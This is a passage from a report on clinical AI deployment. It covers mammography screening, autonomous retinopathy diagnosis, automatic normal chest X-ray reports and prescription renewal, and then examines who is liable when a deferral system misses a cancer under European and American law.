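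In the AI group, the change would have missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers detected, all of which radiologists found among the tagged mammograms. It would also have spared 1,885 women a recall that found no cancer, or about 94 for each cancer missed. A screening programme might accept that trade-off, but 20 is a minimum because it includes only cancers that radiologists noticed in readings that typically took 16 seconds. The number would be about 36 if the control group's higher rate applied.

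The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms as they did before. Those mammograms would contain about 16 cancers per 1,000, compared with six per 1,000 in the full list. As with the chest X-rays that Pesenti and colleagues studied, removing the easy cases would change what radiologists expect to see, which could make them more or less accurate.

A Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, provides a second estimate by comparing AI and radiologists on the same women's mammograms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports that AI with one radiologist found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. Both results met the study's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. Radiologists also read these mammograms, so the result for AI alone compares readings and does not describe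 a service without radiologists.

The review also covers a Korean study, AI-STREAM, in which a single radiologist read every mammogram with or without the software's marks. The AI raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women. Combining this study with MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD gives an average improvement of 13%, but the review advises against using that figure because the three studies tested different uses of the software. In AI-STREAM it advised a single reader, in MASAI it chose how many people read each mammogram, and in ScreenTrustCAD it replaced a reader. The average therefore gives little information about the effect of any arrangement a programme could adopt.

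### Diabetic eye disease

LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, goes further than the mammography systems by making a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. It tests for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care practice photograph the patient's eyes. If the software detects more than mild retinopathy, it recommends a visit to an eye specialist. Otherwise, it recommends another test in a year. If the photographs are too poor for a diagnosis, the patient needs new ones or an examination by a specialist.

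*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* summarises the trial that led to the software's authorisation in the United States. In that trial, the software could assess 96.1% of 900 primary care patients. It detected 87.2% of those with the disease and cleared 90.7% of those without it. It became the first AI that the Food and Drug Administration authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician's interpretation.

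Suppose 1,000 patients have usable photographs and 100 of them have the disease. At these rates, the software would refer 87 of the 100, along with about 84 healthy patients. A specialist would examine these 171 people and could correct every false alarm. The other 829, including 13 with the disease, would go home without a clinician having looked at their photographs. A specialist therefore makes the final decision only when the software's result is positive, and a negative result is in effect final, at least until the next test.

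The software follows a fixed referral rule, like the screening version of Rajpurkar and Topol's case allocation. It refers patients when it detects disease, whether or not a specialist would read their photographs better.

The usual comparison between a model and a clinician may also be the wrong one here, because without the model some patients would miss their specialist appointment and not be examined. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomised trial, ACCESS, in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100%. For a patient who would otherwise go unexamined, software that detects 87% of disease is a large improvement, even if a specialist would detect more. This argument does not apply to mammograms that two radiologists already read.

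The same paper notes that clinicians don't read the photographs that the software clears, so such systems get no continual feedback, a drawback they share with deferral systems.

LumineticsCore has been used in routine American health care for some years. Saenz, Harned and colleagues (2023) report in *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, covers this kind of test nationally under billing code 92229, and that commercial insurers followed. Michael Abràmoff, one of the paper's authors, is at the company that makes the software and led the software's main trial. In its 2025 edition, the AMA gives the same code as its example of an autonomous service and states that no physician has to interpret the result.

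The example doesn't fit entirely into one of the AMA's three levels. The software makes the diagnosis without a physician, but somebody has to act on its recommendation about referral. A primary care doctor who thought the photographs were misleading could decline to refer the patient, or send a patient with a negative result to a specialist anyway. The service therefore resembles Level I in how referrals are decided.

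### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink is the service closest to the X-ray system in the case of the woman with the cough, where the system either decides or defers. Saenz and colleagues report that the European Union has approved it for automatic reporting of normal chest X-rays. If the software classifies a film as normal with high confidence, it writes the report and no radiologist has to open the film. Any other film goes to a radiologist, who makes the diagnosis.

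The danger with any rule that clears only normal films is that it will miss disease. If ChestLink overlooked the faint shadow behind the woman's collarbone, her doctor could still look at the film herself. Saenz and colleagues mention an internal medicine physician doing this, but such a physician has less training in reading X-rays than the radiologist the software bypassed.

"Normal" is also a much broader claim for a chest X-ray than for a retinal photograph. LumineticsCore has to rule out one disease, while ChestLink has to rule out a tumour, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lungs, a broken rib and many rarer problems, including some with too few cases in old records to test the software on them properly. A cautious threshold reduces the danger of missing something, but the software then reports fewer films and saves less work.

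European approval allows a hospital to use ChestLink this way, but the hospital could instead have a radiologist confirm each automatic report before it goes out. The radiologist would then have decision authority over every film, even though the product was the same.

### Language models that talk to patients

A language model can both collect and analyse the information for a decision. Google has tested a restricted version of AMIE, its system for medical conversations, that separates these two steps from the decision. The software interviews the patient but is not allowed to give individual medical advice. It writes a summary with a proposed diagnosis and treatment plan, and a primary care physician reviews and edits these before the patient receives anything.

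Google's researchers tested this arrangement in 2025 with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. Like AMIE, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and another group of physicians interviewed the patients and left the advice to a supervising physician. Evaluators rated AMIE's interviews and proposed plans more highly than the clinicians'. The actors worked from scripted symptoms, so the study has the same limitation as AMIE's earlier tests.

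The restricted AMIE is an advisory system when judged by what happens if the physician does nothing, because the patient gets no advice until the physician approves it. But the physician reviews the case after the software has interviewed the patient, and she relies on its record of that conversation. To learn anything the software failed to ask about, she would have to contact the patient herself.

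Utah has gone further by letting software from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. The pilot, which the state announced in January 2026, covers about 190 common medicines for patients who already take them. It excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and injections. The software asks the patient questions and either renews the prescription or, if it is uncertain, passes the request to a physician.

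Under the plan, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the software can renew prescriptions in that class without a review of each one, or defer the decision to a physician. The product and the patient's experience of it need not change when this happens.

A review of 250 cases can detect common mistakes but not rare ones. Even if physicians found no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2%, by the rule of thumb that divides three by the number of cases. At that rate, 10,000 later renewals would include about 120 errors. Many might be harmless, such as renewing a medicine the patient no longer needs, but a dangerous interaction that affects one patient in 1,000 would probably not appear among the first 250. To learn whether the software was making such mistakes, Utah would need to keep checking a sample of renewals and find out what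 happened to the patients.

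## Who answers for the outcome

Suppose the faint shadow on the woman's chest X-ray was an early lung cancer, but her report said "normal", and the cancer had spread by the time anyone found it. She may want an explanation, which is a matter of accountability, and compensation, which is a matter of liability. Who owes her either one depends on how the hospital divided the decision between clinicians and AI.

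Up to four acts could have contributed to the mistake: advising, deciding, deferring (or failing to defer) and setting the threshold for deferral. If people are accountable for what they control, as in the American Medical Association's October framework, different people may have to answer for different acts, even on the same film.

### One missed cancer, traced three ways

Suppose first that the hospital uses AI advice. The model draws a box around the shadow and gives it a score of 0.62, but the radiologist takes the shadow for an old scar and dismisses it. The decision was hers, so she has to explain why she rejected correct advice. The hospital may have to explain whether her reading list left her time to look properly. The developer has little to answer for, unless its software raised so many false alarms that radiologists learned to ignore the boxes. If the model had marked nothing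 and she had also missed the shadow, the developer would have to explain the bad advice, but she would still be answerable for the report because she signed it.

In a deferral system, the model may score a film that shows cancer as clearly normal, so the rejector does not pass it to a radiologist and the report goes out. No clinician makes a decision about the film. The radiologist on duty never opens it, and the doctor who ordered it has little reason to question a normal result. Only the hospital and the developer are left to explain why the model missed the cancer and why the system did not pass the film to someone who might have spotted it.

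The failure to defer is the harder of the two to prove. In the earlier example of 200 films with a faint shadow, the model did slightly better than radiologists on average, but radiologists did better when the shadow lay behind the collarbone. On the woman's film, it lay partly behind the collarbone. Her lawyer would cite the collarbone films, and the hospital would cite the average. To prove carelessness, she would have to show that the developer or the hospital should have separated the collarbone films from the rest, for example because past readings already showed that radiologists did better on them.

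Finally, the system may defer the film and the radiologist may miss the cancer. She made the decision and has to answer for it. The deferral may still have been correct, because a radiologist can be the better choice for such a film and still sometimes misread it. The hospital may have to explain why it hid the model's score of 0.62 from her. It may also have to say whether it warned her not to take a deferral as a sign that the film was normal, since clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment missed somewhat more disease when the model withheld its predictions.

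| What happened | The clinician explains | The hospital explains | The developer explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model flagged the shadow and the radiologist dismissed it | Why she dismissed it | Whether she had enough time and training | Whether frequent false alarms made the flags easy to ignore |
| The model kept the film and reported "normal" | Nothing, if no clinician saw the film | Why it let the software report such films, and how it checked them | Why the model missed the cancer and the rejector kept the film |
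| The system deferred the film and the radiologist missed the cancer | Why she missed it | Her workload, and what it told her about the film | How it estimated radiologists' accuracy |

Baum and Laux argue that setting limits in advance is a separate kind of control with its own form of accountability. Whoever set the threshold has to answer whether it suitably limits what the model may decide, which is a different question from whether a single report was acceptable. One missed cancer can't settle it. In the earlier example of 1,000 films, the rule with the fewest errors still left 54 wrong answers that no clinician saw. A committee that chose such a rule could truthfully tell the woman that the rule reduced errors overall, but it would also have to tell her that it had accepted some errors like hers in advance.

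### Blame without control

The law makes it easy to find someone to blame when a model advises, but Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, argue that it is often the wrong person. They compare a clinician with the final say, who can absorb liability, to a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from a machine. Under guidance from the National Health Service in England, a healthcare professional must take the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. But that professional did not design the model or choose its training data, and may not know, for instance, that it is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds.

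Lawton and colleagues, who write mainly about English law, explain why patients would sue the clinician rather than the developer. To win a claim against the developer, a patient has to identify a defect in opaque software and prove that it caused the harm, which takes expensive experts. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence. Her employer usually pays, under a rule called vicarious liability, but only if the court first finds that she was at fault. She could ask the developer to contribute, but she would face the same problems of proof as the patient, and the developer's contract may rule out such claims.

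Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023) make a moral version of the argument in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure and so protects others who contributed to it, as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers. On the account they use, someone is responsible for a harm if she could have acted otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the result. Developers meet both conditions, because they choose to build software that influences care and can foresee that some of its advice will be wrong. A clinician is often less free than she appears, because her hospital may have bought the software on official advice, her insurer may expect her to use it, and her patient may ask for it. They conclude that clinicians and developers should share responsibility.

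One reply is that a named decision-maker protects patients. The clinician in charge has always had to weigh advice from colleagues and machines, and it is her job to notice when it is wrong. She can also answer to the patient for the decision, as the AMA wants, and the patient's claim is easier to win. Lawton and colleagues' own account of the law supports this last point, because the features that make the clinician an unfair target also make it easier for the patient to get compensation.

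Smith and colleagues answer that a clinician can be responsible for missing an error only if she could have spotted it. She can question a colleague's reasoning, but she may have no way to check the reasoning of an opaque model, especially one the hospital bought because it outperforms her. They add that a lawsuit can harm a clinician even when her employer pays, and that developers have less reason to improve their products if clinicians take the blame.

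How much control a clinician has over AI advice depends on the software and on how much time she has to check it. When software draws a box around a suspicious area on an X-ray, a radiologist can look at the area herself, so she has some control over whether to accept the finding. She has much less control over a risk score calculated from hundreds of laboratory values, or over any output she has ten seconds to approve. The more a hospital relies on her signature without giving her the means to check, the more she becomes a "liability sink", held liable for errors she had little chance to catch.

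A named clinician need not carry the whole liability. Lawton and colleagues discuss a proposal for insurance that pools the risk between clinicians and software companies. The clinician would still explain the decision to the patient, but a shared fund would pay for harm linked to the software. They also suggest changing the software's output. For a patient with diabetes, it could predict the results of each treatment instead of recommending one, and the clinician and patient would then choose together. Lawton and colleagues think clinicians would accept liability more readily for a decision they understood and controlled.

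Radiologists are divided over who should take legal responsibility for a harmful AI result. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take it, and another 41% wanted to share it with the manufacturer.

### How mock jurors judge clinicians

Most malpractice cases end in private settlements or take years to reach a verdict, so researchers have tested people's reactions with invented cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one experiment, by Michael Bernstein and colleagues. More than 1,300 American adults acted as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, identifies the second as lung cancer and gives some further figures from the paper. These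 are the results for the brain bleed:

| What participants learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and they learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |
| The AI found it, and they learned that half of its positive results are wrong | 49% |

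For the missed cancer, 79% found the radiologist liable if the AI had detected it and 64% if the AI had missed it too. So in the woman's case, a radiologist who dismissed the model's box would probably face a greater risk of being found liable than one whose model had also missed the shadow.

The jurors' reaction is partly reasonable, because an AI's success shows the bleed was detectable. But they know the patient was bleeding, while the radiologist had to judge an alert that could have been false. If half of the AI's alerts are false, a careful radiologist will reject many of them. Participants became much more lenient when they learned this.

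Radiologists who expect such judgments have a reason to accept alerts they believe are wrong. Some hospitals keep permanent records of what the AI found, so a lawyer can later look for an alert that the radiologist rejected. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that this caution leads to anxiety and further tests for patients and raises the cost of health care. Such caution would also weaken the case for giving clinicians the final say, since a clinician who is afraid to overrule the software can't correct its mistakes.

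A 2026 study by the same group, reported in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, tested whether the workflow affects perceived liability. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty of care when she had read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% when she had read it once before the flag and once after.

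Her patient was no better off in the second version, in which she missed the bleed on both readings. The study didn't examine why participants were more lenient, but they may have taken the extra reading as a sign of care. A hospital could reduce its legal risk by having radiologists record an answer before they see the AI's. It is less clear whether patients would benefit, because the veterinary radiologists who used this workflow in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment hardly ever changed their first answers.

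Other experiments concern treatment. According to Saenz and colleagues, legal scholars have sorted physicians' use of AI into eight scenarios and expect liability in only two, when the physician rejects a correct recommendation for standard care or follows a wrong recommendation for nonstandard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested such predictions on 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where independent court-appointed medical experts largely determine whether a physician was careless.

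Participants considered a case in which a patient with ovarian cancer was harmed after a physician either followed or rejected an AI's advice on her chemotherapy dose. They rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful physician could have made the same decision. The analysis covered 1,202 American adults, 248 German physicians and 1,358 German adults, who took part in 2023 and 2024.

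| Dose given | Dose the AI recommended | American adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

In the American sample, the AI's agreement raised the physician's rating by 0.42 points whichever dose she gave. The German ratings show the same pattern, although some of the differences could be due to chance. None of the three groups judged following nonstandard advice more harshly than rejecting it, contrary to what the scholars expected. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily discourage physicians from using AI. The results also suggest that the law may discourage physicians from overruling the AI, at least when it recommends standard care.

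In two 2026 studies, Choi, Kim and colleagues found that people were more likely to hold a hospital responsible, complain or consider suing when AI was involved in the harm than when only a physician was. The reaction was weaker when physicians worked actively with the AI, according to the Institute of Metabolic Science at the University of Cambridge, where some of the researchers work.

All of this evidence comes from people who read short descriptions. Real jurors hear from opposing experts and discuss the case before reaching a verdict. The scenarios also don't include a deferral system. If people blame hospitals less when a physician is visibly involved, they might judge a hospital harshly when nobody read the film, but this is a guess. It is also unclear how jurors would react to learning that a hospital had hidden the model's score from a radiologist who missed a cancer on a deferred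 film.

### Whether liability should follow autonomy

When the model reads a film without deferring to a radiologist, no clinician makes the decision, so none can be the "liability sink". That is fairer to clinicians, but it could leave the woman worse off. Vicarious liability requires an employee who did something wrong, and the radiologist who never saw the film did nothing wrong. The woman would have to show that the hospital itself was careless or that the software was defective. Lawton and colleagues expect autonomous systems to test these rules.

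Many writers want clinicians to carry less liability as software becomes more autonomous. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (Iong, 2026) proposes keeping clinicians primarily responsible for decisions they make with assistive AI and placing more liability on organisations as autonomy grows. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (Zhang, 2026) proposes four levels of AI based on how much the AI decides, each with different liability and duties to inform patients.

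The AMA has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous AI must accept liability for its failures and misdiagnoses. The maker of LumineticsCore, which diagnoses diabetic eye disease, has said it accepts liability for the results when clinics use the product as intended and carries malpractice insurance. The contract determines how much such promises help. Saenz and colleagues, who include a founder of that company, note that developers may also limit their total liability to the hospital or require the hospital to cover harm that its own staff cause.

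A good argument for making developers pay is that they know the most about the model, can correct a fault for every hospital that uses it, and can include the cost of insurance in the price. In a clear example of developer negligence from Saenz and colleagues, a developer tests a model on cases that were also in its training data, which makes the model look more accurate than it is.

The argument is weaker if the hospital controls how much the model decides. Suppose the developer recommends that the software report only films that score below 0.02, and a hospital short of radiologists raises the threshold to 0.05. The woman's film scored 0.04. At the recommended threshold, a radiologist would have read it, so the hospital has to answer for leaving it to the model. If the film had scored 0.01, the model would have reported it at either threshold, and the developer's recommendation would be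 the one to examine. The software reports the film without a clinician in both cases, but a different party chose the threshold that mattered.

A deferral system's decision is easier to investigate than a radiologist's. If the hospital has kept the score and the settings, an investigator can work out whether another threshold would have sent the film to a radiologist. Nobody can rerun a radiologist's judgment to find out whether she would have accepted a box with a higher score.

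A patient should not have to investigate this before anyone pays her. Iong discusses a rule under which a hospital could never pass its duty of care to a machine. The woman could then claim against the hospital, which could recover money from the developer if the software was at fault. This seems to suit deferral better than moving all liability to the developer, because the hospital chose to use the system, has the records and can probably pay. Iong warns that the rule might discourage hospitals from adopting useful AI.

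A court would still need a standard for judging the software. Lawton and colleagues ask whether an AI that the law treated as part of the clinical team should have to perform like a reasonable AI or like a reasonable clinician. A developer that objected to the clinician's standard as too high would be admitting that its product is worse than the people it replaces. The harder case is a model that does better than radiologists on average but misses a cancer that almost any radiologist would have seen. The miss would be careless by the clinician's standard, even though the model's average performance justified the hospital's decision to use it.

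Some philosophers and lawyers have proposed making the AI itself a legal person that patients could sue. Iong rejects this because people would still have to fund any compensation, and because those who built or deployed the system might escape responsibility. No jurisdiction has adopted the idea.

### European law

#### Human oversight under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies most medical AI as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article does not require a clinician to approve every medical result, so a deferral system could comply if people monitored it and could intervene.

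A weekly audit of kept films might not be enough, because it comes after the reports have taken effect. Baum and Laux also warn about having the same person make decisions and oversee the system, as a radiologist would if she read the deferred films and monitored the kept ones. They recommend that someone independent review the overall pattern of results. In a hospital, a separate audit team could do this.

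These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, was in force by late July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It delays the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For AI in medical devices, the law firm Taylor Wessing gives the new date as 2 August 2028, a year later than before. Lawmakers considered leaving medical devices mainly to the existing device rules, but the final text keeps them under both those rules and the Act. No court has yet applied Article 14 to a hospital's deferral system.

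The EU AI Act also affects who answers for a threshold. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that an organisation that substantially modifies someone else's AI system takes on the developer's duties. A hospital that retrained its rejector on local cases might take on those duties, while one that chose a threshold within the range the developer allows probably would not. No court has yet ruled on where the boundary lies.

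#### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already applies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this broadly in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, about a German credit agency that calculated scores for lenders. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender grants or refuses the loan.

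The "normal" report on a film that the AI doesn't defer to a clinician is the part of a deferral system most likely to count as an automated decision. No person contributed to the report, and it may end the search for a cancer. The hospital could argue that the doctor who ordered the film still decides what to do next. But if she almost always relies on the report, she resembles the lender in *SCHUFA*, where the court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

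The choice to defer a film is less likely to count as a legal "decision", because its only direct effect is that a radiologist reads the film. The choice to keep one is harder to separate from the report that follows, so a court might treat the two as one decision. *SCHUFA* could even apply to AI advice if radiologists approved almost everything the model found. The Court of Justice has not ruled on any of these medical cases, and Baum and Laux offer their own definitions but treat the legal meaning of "decision" as an open question.

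A hospital could still use automated decisions under one of the exceptions to Article 22. Because health data have extra protection, it would need either the patient's explicit consent or a law that allows the processing for reasons of substantial public interest, with safeguards for the patient. One safeguard the GDPR mentions is the right to ask for human intervention. A woman who has just received a normal result has little reason to use this right, unlike someone who knows she has been refused a loan.

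Baum and Laux compare the two laws. As worded, Article 22 depends on whether a human took part in the decision, so a clinician who approves every report without looking might satisfy it. Article 14 depends on whether people can oversee the system effectively. They argue that good oversight under Article 14 could protect patients better than a merely formal approval. If they are right, a hospital that carefully audited the films its AI kept might protect patients better than one where a tired radiologist signed every report, although the second hospital would be less likely to breach the wording of Article 22.

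#### Liability for defective software

Neither law mainly concerns compensation for a missed cancer. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier for patients to prove claims against developers, but has since withdrawn the proposal. The main change is therefore the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

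Lawton and colleagues list problems with the old directive, which dates from 1985. Software supplied without hardware appears not to count as a product, and courts judge whether a product is defective as of the time of supply, which leaves out later updates and learning. The new directive explicitly covers software, including AI, and takes account of a product's ability to keep learning and of updates that the manufacturer controls. If a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely.

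These rules should make it easier to claim against a developer, but a missed cancer doesn't by itself prove a defect. The legal test is whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, and nobody can expect a model to find every cancer. A patient would have a stronger case if the model performed much worse than the developer claimed, or if it failed on a type of scanner the developer said it supported. No court has decided how the new standard applies to a model that misses some cancers but fewer than radiologists do, or to a rejector that keeps a film it should have deferred.

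The directive does not make hospitals strictly liable for their medical decisions, so claims about a badly chosen threshold or missing audits will usually fall under each country's own negligence law. It also does not replace the English rules described by Lawton and colleagues, who called for similar reforms in Britain.

### American law

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software. To qualify, software must support a clinician's decision and let her review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on them. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so the X-ray model is a device whether it advises the radiologist or decides cases alone.

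The line matters more for language models that work from written records. A model that suggests diagnoses to a physician and gives its reasons may qualify for the exemption, but the same model would not qualify if it gave diagnoses directly to patients. Developers therefore have an incentive to leave the final decision formally to a clinician. Lawton and colleagues describe a similar incentive in Britain, where a product that its developer presents as clinical support can reach the market faster and at lower cost than one that makes diagnoses. If the clinician has no time to review the model's reasons, she takes on liability for advice she has not checked, and the public also loses the regulator's review.

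FDA authorisation does not settle who pays for a mistake. Malpractice claims generally depend on state law and on what a reasonable physician would have done. Saenz and colleagues expect courts to favour physicians who follow well-tested autonomous AI, partly because some of it has become standard care, as with screening for diabetic eye disease. But Iong points out that a physician who ignored a widely accepted tool might be negligent. Saenz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that only lawsuits would clarify liability. American courts have still not issued a leading judgment on who is liable when a deferral system reads a film itself, instead of passing it to a clinician, and misses a cancer.

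Some states have reserved certain decisions for people. The governor of Illinois signed a law against AI therapy in August 2025, according to the managed-care journal AJMC (2026). In California, a health insurer's software alone may not refuse care as medically unnecessary, because a licensed physician or other qualified professional must make that decision. Utah has taken the opposite approach with its pilot for automatic prescription renewals.

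A 2025 Texas law bears most directly on deferral. It allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review the records created with it, following the state medical board's standards. If this covers a "normal" report that the model writes alone, a practitioner would have to review the report on every film the model keeps, which would cancel most of the time that deferral saves. But because the law refers to records, a practitioner might comply by reading the report without opening the X-ray, and so approve the result with no chance of seeing the shadow.
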